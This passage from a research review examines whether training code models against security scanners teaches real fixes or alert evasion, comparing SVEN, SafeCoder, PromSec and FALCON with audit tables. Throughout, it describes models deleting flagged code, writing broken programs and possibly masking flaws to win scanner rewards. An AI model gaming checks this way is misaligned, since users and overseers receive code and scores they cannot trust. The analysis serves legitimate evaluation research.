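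None of the three uses reinforcement learning on a scanner reward, so their audits bear on the title question only indirectly.

### How the methods work

*Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023) presents SVEN, a method that pushes a model towards secure code without changing its weights. SVEN trains a prefix, a short set of vectors that acts like extra text in front of the prompt. The training data were 803 pairs of vulnerable and repaired programs from GitHub, checked by hand and covering nine CWE types. The scanner, CodeQL, was used only for testing. With a 2.7-billion-parameter CodeGen model, the share of programs on which CodeQL raised no alert rose from 59.1% to 92.3%, excluding duplicates and programs that didn't compile. On a separate set of tasks with functional tests, the pass rate fell from 14.0% to 11.7%.

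SafeCoder fine-tunes a model on security examples mixed with ordinary instructions. In *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, He, Vero and colleagues (2024) searched 145 million code changes on GitHub for likely security fixes. They kept a change only if CodeQL raised an alert on the old code and none on the new code. After cleaning, they had 465 examples, which they combined with SVEN's data. Of the three methods, SafeCoder is the closest to training with a scanner as the reward, because CodeQL both selected training examples and graded the results.

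Across six models, CodeQL found no flaws in about 90% of programs generated after SafeCoder training, compared with 59% to 70% after ordinary instruction tuning. SafeCoder brought no significant gain on flaw types absent from its training data. That result could mean the models learned either security or evasion, since a real fix and a way past CodeQL's rules would both be specific to one type of flaw.

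CodeGuard+ restricts what the model can write and involves no training. In *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024) list, for each task, phrases that the program must contain, such as a check on an array index, and phrases that it must not, such as the name of an unsafe function. The name CodeGuard+ strictly refers to their benchmark of 91 tasks with unit tests, but later audits also use it for the method.

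### When the code also has to work

Fu and colleagues tested SVEN on their benchmark, counting a program as secure if neither CodeQL nor another scanner, Sonar, raised an alert. By SVEN's original measure, 71.91% of its programs were secure, but only 29.14% were both working and secure.

Part of the drop comes from a difference in counting, since the first figure leaves out duplicates and programs that don't compile, while the second includes them. The original model's score also fell by about half, from 53.65% to 26.07%. SVEN was still ahead, but by 3 percentage points instead of 18.

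The published figures show where the rest of the gain went:

| | Original model | With SVEN |
|---|---|---|
| Works, no alert | 26.1% | 29.1% |
| Works, with an alert | 23.8% | 13.8% |
| Does not work | 50.1% | 57.1% |

The share of programs that worked but had an alert fell by 10 points, while the share that worked without an alert rose by only 3. The share of broken programs rose by the other 7. The same two scanners produced both security figures, so the fall from 71.91% to 29.14% includes no flaws that the scanners missed. Any such flaws are within the 29.14%.

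Some of the broken programs were trivial. When asked to check whether a web address responds, SVEN wrote only comments describing the command to run. On a task about deleting an email address from a database, one of its programs sent the query `SELECT?` and passed the address separately. Parameterized queries use the `?` placeholder, but this command is incomplete, so the program fails. SVEN's working-and-secure rate on that task was 74 points lower than the original model's.

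Constrained decoding raised the original CodeGen model's working-and-secure rate to 51.25%, compared with 36.30% for SVEN when both used similar sampling. But someone has to write the constraints for each task, which means knowing in advance what flaw to expect. Telling a model to write secure code takes less work, but *RealSec-bench* (2026), a benchmark built from real projects, reports that general security guidelines didn't reliably prevent vulnerabilities and often led to code that didn't compile.

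### Four methods and three scanners

Dai and colleagues ran a much larger audit, covering seven models. They applied SVEN, SafeCoder, CodeGuard+ and PromSec, the Bandit-guided revision loop described earlier, to open models, and only PromSec to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The tasks came from BigCodeBench, which has 1,140 Python tasks with unit tests, and SecCodePLT+, the researchers' own version of the security benchmark SecCodePLT, which has 1,201 tasks with unit tests written by a language model. The researchers checked every program with CodeQL, Bearer and Bandit.

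CodeQL rated nearly 100% of the programs secure, while on BigCodeBench the scores from Bearer and Bandit were about 25% lower for most models. Qwen2.5-Coder with SafeCoder scored 98.8% under CodeQL, 65.4% under Bearer and 74.8% under Bandit.

The gap was just as large without security training, so that training can't explain it. GPT-4o's ordinary programs scored 99.0%, 64.0% and 74.8%. Not every extra alert points to a real flaw. Bearer's most common alert on the SafeCoder programs, with 200 occurrences, was for weak cryptography, which is dangerous for storing passwords but may be harmless for detecting duplicate files.

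In the hand-checked sample from the first section, which came from Mistral with SVEN, Bandit flagged only 3 of the 21 insecure programs, Bearer flagged 9, and CodeQL flagged 2. Together they flagged at most 14, so all three missed at least seven. CodeQL cleared 40 programs, but 19 of them were insecure, so its approval was weak evidence that a program was secure.

The hand labels are also debatable. In Dai and colleagues' main example of a flaw CodeQL missed, a program runs whatever shell script the caller names. But the task asked for a program that runs a backup script supplied by the caller, so this may not be a flaw. More importantly, they didn't hand-check the programs Mistral wrote before SVEN training. The sample therefore shows many unflagged flaws in a security-trained model's code, but not whether the training added any.

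The researchers also measured the share of programs that passed all their tests without an alert from any of the three scanners. On BigCodeBench, most methods lowered this share, and PromSec more than halved it for Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder. CodeGuard+ raised it for CodeLlama and Mistral, but it had an advantage because the researchers chose its constraints using the scanners' alerts on the original model's programs. The SecCodePLT+ tasks were too hard for the results to show much. GPT-4o solved only 8.7% of them, and the significance tests in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2026), the published version of the study, showed few clear differences there.

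PromSec is the most relevant of the four methods, because it optimizes code against a scanner. Bearer played no part in that loop, so it provides a partly independent check. Each cell shows the result before and after PromSec:

| Model and tasks | No Bandit alert | No Bearer alert | Passes all tests | Passes tests, no alert from any scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, BigCodeBench | 75.4 → 84.7% | 64.5 → 73.3% | 50.8 → 31.7% | 32.2 → 24.5% |
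| GPT-4o, BigCodeBench | 74.8 → 74.5% | 64.0 → 68.6% | 60.4 → 46.2% | 37.7 → 35.6% |
| GPT-3.5, SecCodePLT+ | 81.3 → 80.4% | 73.2 → 72.4% | 5.7 → 6.0% | 3.1 → 3.2% |
| GPT-4o, SecCodePLT+ | 80.4 → 84.0% | 75.1 → 77.8% | 8.7 → 7.3% | 4.0 → 3.5% |

In the first row, PromSec's gain on Bandit carried over to Bearer almost in full, but the share of programs that passed their tests fell by 19 points. Deleting risky code will improve a program's results on almost any scanner, so agreement between scanners is weak evidence of a real fix unless someone also runs the code.

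DeepSeek-Coder and Mistral improved on SecCodePLT+ when scored by Bandit but declined when scored by Bearer. Evasion of Bandit would produce this pattern, but so could false alarms from Bearer, which made up 6 of its 15 alerts in the hand-checked sample. Nobody inspected these programs to determine the cause.

### Deleting code to get a clean report

Dai and colleagues did inspect one group by hand, to learn why programs stopped working. They took DeepSeek-Coder's BigCodeBench programs that had worked but triggered an alert, and looked at those that became scanner-clean and broken after each method. The published percentages imply that 146 programs started out working and flagged. The last column gives a comparison from programs that started out working and clean:

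| Method | Flagged programs that became clean but broken | Of these, code deleted | Of these, flaw missed by scanners | Clean programs that stayed clean but broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 69 (47%) | 75% | 3% | 59% |
| SafeCoder | 20 (14%) | 60% | 25% | 28% |
| CodeGuard+ | 31 (21%) | 68% | 3% | 40% |
| PromSec | 63 (43%) | 92% | 0% | 70% |

Of the 183 inspected cases, 143 had lost the code that caused the alert, and 8 had a flaw that the scanners missed. The rest included programs for a different task, programs with missing imports, and nonsense such as the word "task" repeated.

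The group includes only broken programs, so it leaves out any that still worked after a method silenced an alert, which are the cases that matter for evasion. It therefore doesn't show that deletion is about 18 times as common as unflagged flaws overall. SafeCoder's 25% also represents only five programs.

The last column suggests that much of the damage had little to do with alerts. With every method, programs that started clean were more likely than flagged programs to end up clean but broken. On BigCodeBench, the clean programs did worse in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and method. If the methods mainly deleted dangerous code, programs with no flagged code should have broken less often. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a flagged program could also break and keep its alert.

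Deletion can also occur without a scanner reward. SVEN and SafeCoder both train the model away from insecure code and towards secure code, and a model might learn what to avoid before it learns what to write instead. A scanner reward would add a direct incentive to delete code, as it did for the refiner that learned to delete all its code.

### Where "7 to 21 times" comes from

Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) claim in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* that scanners overestimate the security of code from SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec by a factor of 7 to 21. They used CodeSecEval, a set of Python tasks with unit tests that check both function and security.

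The ratio is the share of programs that CodeQL cleared, divided by the share that passed these tests. For SafeCoder it is 64.8% ÷ 3.0%, or 21.6. Both shares count every program the model was supposed to produce, including those it failed to write:

| | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| No CodeQL alert | 66.3% | 64.8% | 98.5% |
| Passes the tests | 5.8% | 3.0% | 13.3% |
| Runs but fails a test | 27.6% | 33.4% | 26.7% |
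| Does not work | 46.0% | 37.0% | 60.0% |
| Published ratio | 11.4 | 21.6 | 7.4 |
| Lowest possible ratio without the broken programs | 3.5 | 9.3 | 2.9 |

A broken program raises the ratio even if it contains no flaw. The last row removes as much of this effect as possible by subtracting every broken program, on the assumption that CodeQL cleared them all. The ratios fall by more than half but stay well above 1.

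A program that runs can fail a test because it is vulnerable or because it gives the wrong answer. The published table combines the two, so the remaining failures are still not a count of missed flaws. Up to a third of the expected programs could have had an unflagged flaw, but the true number could be far lower. *Toward Secure Code Generation* describes a later version of the benchmark that tests function and security separately, which could settle the question.

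Tessa and colleagues also state that 37% to 60% of the "secure" outputs don't work, but those percentages are shares of all expected programs, not of the ones that scanners cleared. Of the programs that CodeQL cleared, 50–69% don't work for SVEN, 44–57% for SafeCoder and about 60% for PromSec, so the corrected figures are mostly higher.

The "does not work" category includes some near misses as well as useless code. Two PromSec programs failed without containing a hidden vulnerability. One generated an encryption key properly, but as a stand-alone script instead of the function the task asked for, so the test couldn't find it. The other assumed that a web request was a dictionary and crashed.

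### Changing the wording of the task

The same audit tested whether the methods still worked when the comments in a prompt changed. One change reversed security advice, for example from "validate inputs" to "disable input validation". Another turned the instructions into a beginner's question. Tessa and colleagues report that only 3% to 17% of programs both worked and were secure under these conditions.

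This range comes from a combined verdict that should require approval from CodeQL, Bandit, a GPT-4o judge and the unit tests, but the numbers don't fit that description. With the original prompts, SafeCoder's combined rate was 10.2%, although only 3.0% of its programs passed the tests. For SVEN and SafeCoder, the combined rates almost exactly match the share of programs that GPT-4o approved, so its approval seems to have determined most of the combined verdicts.

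The researchers spot-checked GPT-4o's verdicts but give no error rate. GPT-4o may flag secure programs as insecure, as other judges have. In Dai and colleagues' hand-checked sample, a Qwen judge flagged 18 of the 21 secure programs and a Llama judge flagged all of them. GPT-4o was less extreme, since more programs passed its review than passed the tests. By the tests alone, the share of programs that both worked and were secure with altered prompts was even lower, between 1.3% and 4.8%.

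The combined rates were already low with the original wording, at 7.0% to 15.5%, so the altered prompts were not the main cause. Reversing the security advice raised the rate by about 2 points for SVEN and PromSec, but the beginner's question cut SVEN's rate from 7.0% to 3.4% and SafeCoder's from 10.2% to 4.3%. SafeCoder's decline was partly due to missing answers, as its output fell from 73.4% to 45.7% of the expected programs.

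PromSec shows that a scanner score can reveal little about this kind of failure. With reversed advice, CodeQL cleared 99.4% of its programs, up from 98.5%, but the share that passed the tests fell from 13.3% to 3.1%. In a separate experiment graded only by Bandit, every alteration improved PromSec's score. Adding 200 lines of code that never runs raised it from 88% to 98%. Tessa and colleagues suggest that the score rose because harder inputs trigger more rounds of repair, but they also suspect that it is inflated. They didn't test whether those programs worked.

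### Do the gains hide flaws?

In *Position*, a June 2026 position paper, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues argue that models may achieve the reported gains by masking vulnerabilities instead of learning to write secure code. They reason that scanners check only part of what makes code secure, so training against them encourages shortcuts. They present much of this as hypothesis, and most of their evidence comes from the audits above.

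The position paper overstates part of its case when it says that scanners such as CodeQL and Bandit work by "syntactic pattern matching", without any semantic understanding of security. That is a fair description of many Bandit rules, but CodeQL can also follow data through a program. He and Vechev used a CodeQL query that looks for places where a program uses a pointer that may be null, which depends on the program's behaviour rather than its wording. The position paper's own appendix attributes a CodeQL miss to taint tracking that failed at an error-handling block. Merely rewording a program won't avoid a rule that follows the data, because the rewrite has to break the data's path or reach a gap in the analysis.

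That appendix example is one of the clearest cases in the audits of a flaw that a scanner missed. A program by SVEN takes a login token from a web request and loads it with `pickle`, a Python format that can run code when opened. Bandit and GPT-4o flagged the program, but CodeQL did not. However, the task explicitly asked for the token to be loaded this way, so a model without SVEN's training might well have written the same thing. The example therefore doesn't prove that the training produced the flaw.

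Broken code is the best-documented failure. It appears in all three audits, and both Fu and colleagues and Dai and colleagues compared the results with the original model. The evidence for deletion is good but narrower, because the detailed inspection covered one model and one set of tasks. For unflagged flaws, the audits lack a before-and-after check of working programs. None of them took programs that lost their alerts but still passed their functional tests, then attacked them or inspected them by hand.

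## How do scanner rewards compare with execution rewards in training?

In the most direct published comparison, models trained with a scanner reward wrote fewer programs that were both working and secure than models trained with a reward based on running the code. But the study doesn't report how many working programs had flaws that the scanner missed, so the gap may not come from evasion. The scanner reward did better in an earlier comparison, but the same scanner supplied the reward and graded the results.

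### How an execution reward works

Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested their own system, FALCON, in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*. One language model, acting as an attacker, reads a program and writes short scripts, called probes, that run the program on hostile input. FALCON runs each probe in an isolated environment and records what the program does, and a separate verifier judges the record.

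For the item search, a probe might submit a name containing a quotation mark and some extra SQL. If that text shows up inside the database command, the program is vulnerable. With a parameterized query, the verifier finds nothing wrong. A probe could also catch the missing permission check on the invoice page by requesting another customer's invoice and recording whether the program returns it. For this test, the task must also specify who is allowed to see the invoice.

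The verifier first looks for crashes, then applies 21 fixed rules about behaviour, such as a program reading a file outside its intended folder. A language model judges any cases still unclear. In training, Le and colleagues used only the crash check and the fixed rules, and a program lost the security reward only if one of these detected a violation. This avoids penalizing secure code, but FALCON still gives a vulnerable program full security credit if no probe triggers the flaw, or if no probe produces usable evidence.

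A probe can also produce false evidence, for instance by replacing the function it is supposed to attack. FALCON checks for this, and on one benchmark it discarded 11% of 24,515 probes.

On the hostile inputs from the CWEval benchmark's own tests, FALCON's crash check and fixed rules were right 97.5% of the time. CodeQL, which analyzes source code, was right 56.7% of the time and missed 66% of the insecure cases. This comparison favors FALCON because the benchmark's inputs were already chosen to expose the flaws, whereas an attacker normally has to find such inputs. When GPT-5.4 attacked its own CWEval programs with a single probe per task, FALCON detected a violation on 20% of tasks. With 10 to 20 probes requested per task, it detected one on 40%, so a small number of probes can miss many flaws.

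### Four kinds of feedback in a repair loop

Before training any models, Le and colleagues compared four kinds of feedback in a revision loop. GPT-5.4-mini wrote programs for CWEval's 119 tasks and revised them over five rounds. CWEval's tests for function and security stayed hidden throughout. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of programs that each source of feedback judged secure and in the working-and-secure rate on the hidden tests:

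| Source of feedback | Change in its own score | Change on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 | +25.2 |
| CodeQL | +5.0 | +6.7 |
| Language model judging the source code | +16.0 | 0.0 |
| Security tests written by the attacker | +11.8 | −1.7 |

The gain from the CodeQL reward was small, but all of it carried over to the hidden tests. If the model had mostly been silencing alerts, CodeQL's score would have risen while the hidden score stayed flat, as happened with the language-model judge. Kadam's scanner loop produced a similar gain, raising the working-and-secure rate on CWEval by 5 to 8 points.

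However, a gain of 6.7 points is only eight tasks. The published rates all correspond to whole numbers of tasks, so each kind of feedback probably had just one run. Results also varied a lot by language. With the language-model judge, the model gained six tasks in Python but lost four in C++ and two in Go, for a net change of zero. Some of the eight tasks gained with CodeQL may also have been functional repairs, since the hidden score requires a program to work.

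The fourth row shows that running the code is not enough. In that setup, the attacker wrote complete tests, including the output it expected from a secure program, and a wrong expectation can lead the coding model to change correct code. In FALCON, the attacker supplies only inputs, and the coding model receives the exact input that exposed the flaw and a record of what happened. This feedback is more useful than a typical scanner alert, so FALCON's advantage in this loop may come from better explanations as well as more accurate verdicts.

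FALCON's gains were smaller on SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 tasks in which a coding agent edits an existing project. Averaged over three agent systems, the share of tasks that passed the security criteria rose by 3 to 5 percentage points with FALCON, depending on the model. For GPT-5.4, it rose from 20.3% to 25.3%.

### Six rewards in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model receives only a score, so the quality of the explanations no longer matters. Le and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using GRPO. They took their 655 training tasks and 164 test tasks from the REAL study, and they gave every program the reward

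reward = 0.5 × share of unit tests passed + 0.5 × security score

The settings differed only in their security score. One used REAL's scanner, another used FALCON, and a third used SecCodePRM, a model that Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2026) trained to score the security of code step by step as it is written. The other three each averaged two of these scores.

Attacking every new program from scratch would have been too expensive. Instead, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters read the original models' answers to the training tasks and wrote one fixed set of probes, which FALCON reused throughout training. Each setting had three runs with different random seeds and went through the training tasks 50 times. The benchmark's own functional and security tests, which supplied no part of the security score, then graded programs for the 164 test tasks:

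| Security score in training | Working and secure, 3 billion parameters | Working and secure, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| REAL's scanner | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| SecCodePRM | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| REAL's scanner + SecCodePRM | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON + REAL's scanner | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| FALCON + SecCodePRM | 52.0% | 77.3% |

(The paper gives the last two rows without labels, so the table assumes they follow the same order as its other results.)

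FALCON beat the scanner by 10.5 points with the smaller model and 11.6 with the larger, or roughly 17 and 19 of the 164 tasks. The training reward rose steadily in all six settings, though the paper shows this only as curves. With the smaller model, the hidden-test score eventually fell in the scanner and SecCodePRM settings while the training reward kept rising, which Le and colleagues describe as consistent with over-optimization.

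The paper doesn't report a score for the untrained models, but Yao and colleagues, who developed REAL, found that these models passed all the unit tests on 28% and 30% of the same test tasks. The share of tasks on which their code was both working and secure was probably no higher than that. Training with the scanner reward therefore seems to have improved both models, the larger one by at least 27 points. But half of the reward came from unit tests, which may explain much of the improvement.

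### Why the scanner reward did worse

The scanner-trained models may have written more flaws that the scanner misses, but there are other possible explanations. Le and colleagues don't report function and security separately for this experiment or describe inspecting individual programs from the trained models. A lower score could therefore mean more insecure programs or more broken ones.

False alarms could cause the second problem. Le and colleagues chose FALCON's cautious training reward because repeatedly penalizing correct code could lead a model to write overly defensive programs that work less well. REAL's scanner, by contrast, is designed to prioritise catching flaws over avoiding false alarms.

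*Peer Pressure* (2026), which trains attacking and defending models against each other, tested a scanner whose errors were mostly false alarms. It compared the scanner's verdicts with real exploits on 600 code changes by the attacking models. The scanner missed 19 of the 409 exploitable changes (5%) and flagged 35 of the 191 where no exploit worked (18%). CodeQL's miss rate on CWEval was far higher, at 66%, so the balance between misses and false alarms depends heavily on the scanner and the code.

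Ordinary overfitting could also contribute. The training reward measures performance on tasks the model has practised 50 times, whereas the hidden tests use new tasks and a different security check. The scanner's verdicts on the 164 test programs would help distinguish overfitting from evasion. If the scanner also raised more alerts on those programs, the model had failed to generalize. If its verdicts kept improving while the security test results got worse, that would point to evasion.

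The most important missing comparison is with a model trained only on unit tests. FALCON gives full security credit whenever its probes find nothing. If that happens for every program on a task, the security score has no effect and training depends only on the unit tests. The models trained with FALCON also stayed closer to their starting point. This could mean that FALCON taught security with less disruption, or that its security score often had little effect and training relied mostly on the unit tests.

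### A rough estimate of unflagged flaws

Neither study counted unflagged flaws, but their results can be combined for a rough estimate. When Yao and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model with their scanner and unit tests, 60.4% of its programs for the 164 test tasks worked and raised no alert. When Le and colleagues trained a model with the same scanner, only 38.8% of its programs worked and passed the security tests. If the two trained models wrote similar programs, at least 21.6% of all programs (the difference) worked and raised no alert but failed the security tests.

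Yao and colleagues also trained a version on unit tests alone. Only 20.7% of its programs worked and raised no alert, so its share of working programs with unflagged flaws can't have been higher than that. As a share of working programs, the two limits are:

| Model and reward | Working programs with an unflagged flaw |
|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, unit tests only | at most 27% |
| 3 billion parameters, unit tests and scanner | at least 29% |
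| 7 billion parameters, unit tests only | at most 37% |
| 7 billion parameters, unit tests and scanner | at least 6% |

For the smaller model, this suggests that the scanner reward made unflagged flaws more common, which would be evasion. But the gap is only two points, and it depends on treating two separate training runs as equivalent, even though Yao and colleagues used PPO and Le and colleagues used GRPO. Le and colleagues also saw the smaller model's hidden score fall late in training. For the larger model, the limits allow for either a large fall or a large rise. The estimate justifies running the missing test but can't replace it.

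### What combining rewards adds

Adding REAL's scanner to FALCON raised the smaller model's score by 8 points and the larger model's by about 2, which suggests that the scanner's verdicts were useful despite its blind spots.

The way the reward is calculated helps explain why. Suppose a version of the item search passes every unit test but has a flaw that a probe exposes and the scanner misses. It scores 1 with the scanner alone, 0.5 with FALCON alone and 0.75 with both. If the scanner flags the flaw but no probe exposes it, the scores are 0.5, 1 and 0.75. A parameterized query scores 1 in every case, barring a false alarm, so the combined reward favours this real fix unless the scanner and the probes both miss the flaw.

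Combining REAL's scanner with SecCodePRM didn't help either model. The scanner and SecCodePRM may share blind spots, because both judge source code without running it and some of SecCodePRM's training labels came from static analyzers such as CodeQL. SecCodePRM may also have been a poor match for this experiment. Yu and colleagues built it to detect flaws and rank candidate code, and the data sets they considered for training it are mostly C and C++, whereas the tasks here are in Python. Even so, combining it with FALCON produced the best result in the study.

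### The earlier comparison that favoured the scanner

Yao and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in the comparison mentioned earlier, between their scanner reward and one based on security tests that run the code. Both versions also included the unit-test reward. Each cell shows the result with the test-based reward, then with the scanner reward:

| Tasks and model size | Passes unit tests | No alert | Both |
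|---|---|---|---|
| SecCodePLT+, 0.5 billion | 45.7 / 58.5% | 34.2 / 79.9% | 13.4 / 39.6% |
| SecCodePLT+, 3 billion | 65.2 / 73.8% | 46.3 / 84.8% | 24.4 / 60.4% |
| SecCodePLT+, 7 billion | 63.4 / 75.6% | 47.0 / 82.9% | 31.7 / 61.6% |
| SafeSQL, 0.5 billion | 45.9 / 76.5% | 82.4 / 89.4% | 38.8 / 69.4% |
| SafeSQL, 3 billion | 82.4 / 84.7% | 88.2 / 100% | 74.1 / 84.7% |
| SafeSQL, 7 billion | 84.7 / 85.9% | 89.4 / 100% | 76.5 / 85.9% |

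The scanner graded the last two columns, so only the unit-test column is a fair comparison. The scanner reward did better there in all six rows. Yao and colleagues don't explain why, but the result shows that a scanner reward doesn't always produce less functional code than an execution reward.

In the SafeSQL results, the test-based security reward also improved scanner results. The 3-billion-parameter model's share of programs without alerts fell from 46% to 8% after training with unit tests alone, but rose to 88% with the test-based security reward. For SQL injection, code that passes the security tests therefore also tends to pass the scanner, probably because a parameterized query passes both. It matters more whether models trained against the scanner also write code that passes the security tests. Yao and colleagues had security tests for every task but didn't report how those models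 performed on them.

In both studies, the more successful reward used the same kind of evidence as the grader. This overlap is a less serious problem for FALCON, because its probes were separate from the tests that graded the models, and Le and colleagues didn't use those tests when writing its rules. But probes and tests can both miss a flaw that only an unusual input triggers. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) also notes that SecCodePLT, the source of these tasks, uses a language model to assess some types of flaw, so not all of its verdicts come from running the code.

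### Training with and without a security reward

Wu and colleagues ran the control that the FALCON study lacks, though with a learned reward instead of a scanner. Their 8-billion-parameter judge classifies whether a program has a particular type of flaw. On four sets of labelled code, it detected 81% of the flaws on average, and 59% of its alerts were correct. The reward also depends on how similar the program's length and structure are to those of the original model's answer, which discourages the model from deleting code.

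They trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with and without the judge's verdict. The results average CWEval and CyberSecEval, and the last column gives credit for function only when a program is secure:

| Version | Secure | Function score | Function score, secure programs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.6% | 57.3% | 32.5% |
| Trained without the judge's verdict | 48.1% | 59.7% | 33.2% |
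| Full reward | 54.0% | 56.3% | 35.8% |

The judge's verdict accounts for nearly all of the security gain but slightly reduces functionality. Removing the verdict lowered the security rate by 6.0 points, and removing the length rule instead lowered it by 5.7. Wu and colleagues suggest that the length rule keeps the model looking for small repairs close to its original answer.

On CWEval, which runs the code and was not used in training, the number of secure programs rose from 40 to 46 out of 119 for this model. It rose from 39 to 50 for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 28 to 29 for CodeLlama. Training with a reward based only on reading code can therefore improve results on an execution test, but the gains were uneven, and these figures don't show whether flaws the judge misses became more common.

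Other experiments with scanner rewards don't isolate the security signal. *SynthFix* (2026), for example, combines a Semgrep score with rewards for valid syntax, code structure and other properties, and doesn't measure what the Semgrep score contributes.

*Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025) is a closer model for the missing experiment, though it concerns general code quality. It trained three small models with and without an automatic quality score, then showed people pairs of programs in random order without identifying their source. People preferred the program from the model trained with the score in 78.6% of 159 comparisons, and the extra reward didn't noticeably reduce correctness. This is good evidence that optimizing for an automatic code checker can produce improvements people recognize, but people can recognize tidy code much more easily than secure code.

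## Which checks separate a fix from a silenced alert?

The best published way to tell a fix from a silenced alert is to run the code on hostile input and confirm that it still works as intended, but this test covers only the attacks its writers thought of. A second scanner is much easier to run, but it often misses the same flaws as the first. Learned judges raise many false alarms, and a model may learn to satisfy them too. Manual inspection is the most flexible check, but most samples have been small, and the error rates may change once a model trains against the scanner.

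### Grading with a different scanner

A second scanner can check thousands of programs for little more than the cost of computing time. It catches a silenced alert if its own rules cover the flaw. Suppose a model rewrites the item search so that Bandit's pattern no longer matches, but text a user types still reaches the database as a command. A scanner with taint tracking might follow the text to the query and raise an alert. If the text passes through a library that neither scanner has information about, both will probably miss the flaw.

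Agreement between scanners is weak evidence of a fix when they share blind spots or, like Bandit and Semgrep, share rules. In the JavaScript experiment by Cao and colleagues, 53% of the silencing rewrites within the scope of three scanners escaped all three.

Quan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, tested several training methods on three benchmarks that judge security differently. The first two columns show the share of programs without alerts, and the last shows the working-and-secure rate:

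| Version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | CodeLMSec (CodeQL) | CyberSecEval (its own detector) | CWEval, C and C++ (runs the code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.9% | 61.9% | 28.9% |
| Trained on DiSCo | 80.0% | 57.9% | 23.1% |
| SafeCoder | 87.2% | 70.8% | 19.2% |
| Ordinary PPO | 84.5% | 65.8% | 26.9% |
| SRCode, their own method | 88.7% | 74.8% | 38.5% |

DiSCo is a set of preference pairs that GPT-4o wrote and then revised using alerts from CodeQL and Bandit. Training on it improved the CodeQL score but not the other two scores, and the same happened with two other models. For DeepSeek-Coder, the CodeQL score rose from 57.4% to 84.0%, while the CyberSecEval score fell from 57.9% to 57.4%.

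Evasion of CodeQL would produce this pattern, but there are other explanations. The benchmarks use different tasks, and DiSCo contains only Python, so what a model learns from it may not carry over to other languages. A fairer comparison would run both scanners on the same programs.

SafeCoder improved on CodeQL, which helped select its training data, and also on CyberSecEval's detector, an independent scanner that played no part in the selection. Yet the share of its programs that both worked and were secure fell by almost 10 points. Neither scanner benchmark checks whether the code works, so a program can do well on both by leaving out the risky part.

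A second scanner may also fail to analyze the code. CyberSecEval includes 1,916 code samples that its detector originally flagged as vulnerable. In *CWEval*, Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) ran the detector on the samples as published, and it flagged only 562 (29%). They attribute this to missing dependencies and syntax errors in the incomplete snippets.

### Requiring several scanners to agree

A stricter rule accepts a program only if every scanner clears it. This catches any flaw that at least one scanner detects, but it also rejects any secure program that triggers a false alarm. The benefit depends on how much the scanners' errors overlap. If two scanners miss shares m₁ and m₂ of insecure programs, then

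share that both miss = m₁ × m₂ + c

where c is the covariance of their misses, which is zero if the misses are unrelated and positive if the scanners tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose each scanner misses half of the insecure programs and wrongly flags 10% of the secure ones. These numbers are invented:

| | Insecure programs accepted | Secure programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One scanner | 50% | 10% |
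| Two scanners, unrelated errors | 25% | 19% |
| Two scanners, identical errors | 50% | 10% |

Even in the second row, if half of all programs are insecure, 24% of the accepted ones still have a flaw, compared with 36% for a single scanner. If both scanners make identical errors, the second catches no additional flaws.

In *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided relying on CodeQL alone. On the CodeGuard+ benchmark, they counted a program as secure only if both CodeQL and SonarQube cleared it, and they also required it to pass unit tests. Their method, SafeEdit, changes a small, chosen part of a model's weights, then trains the model further to recover its general coding ability. The share of programs that passed both scanners and the unit tests rose from 44.3% to 50.3%, averaged over eight models. The unit tests rule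 out most deleted or broken code, but a program with a flaw that both scanners miss would still count as secure.

The extra false alarms matter more in training than in a one-off evaluation. A reward that required programs to pass every scanner would repeatedly penalize some secure ones, which could encourage the overcompliance seen in revision loops. It would also leave no scanner outside the reward to serve as an independent check.

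### Hidden security tests

CWEval checks what a program does instead of using a scanner. Each of its 119 tasks has functional tests, security tests and at least two reference solutions. The secure solution must pass all the tests, while the insecure one must pass the functional tests but fail a security test. This confirms that a working program can have the flaw, that the tests can detect it and that a fix doesn't have to break the program.

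The security tests check for different outcomes depending on the flaw. Some set a time limit to catch programs that an attacker could stall. Some compile C code with a tool that reports reads outside the program's allotted memory, and others check whether an attack has altered a database.

In one task, a program must check a web address supplied by the user before redirecting to it. Peng and colleagues found that CodeQL's rule for unsafe redirects caught two faulty versions of the check, missed two others that differed only slightly, and flagged a secure version. A test that submits a hostile address doesn't depend on how the check is written, so it can catch an insecure program that the scanner no longer flags.

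However, a passed test shows only that the program resisted the attack in that test. If a test for the item search puts a quotation mark in the item name but never in the user's name, a program that protects only the item name would pass. A CWEval task also targets one type of weakness, so the program could have a different flaw that the test doesn't cover.

Broken programs can look safe here too, since a function that never contacts the database can't leak anything from it. CWEval therefore reports the working-and-secure rate. Peng and colleagues used it to compare a 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama model with its SafeCoder version:

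| | Original | SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|
| Works | 30.8% | 15.4% |
| Works and is secure | 13.8% | 7.4% |
| Works but is insecure | 17.0% | 8.0% |
| Insecure share of working programs | 55% | 52% |

After training, the model wrote only half as many working programs, and those were almost as likely to be insecure as before. The third row is therefore misleading on its own, because it seems to show that training removed more than half of the flaws. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to avoid security-sensitive code altogether.

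The main constraint is skilled labour, because people have to design each task, write the attack and verify both solutions. Peng and colleagues say limited staff kept the benchmark small. With so few tasks, a modest change in a model's score can be hard to distinguish from chance.

### Current scores on CWEval

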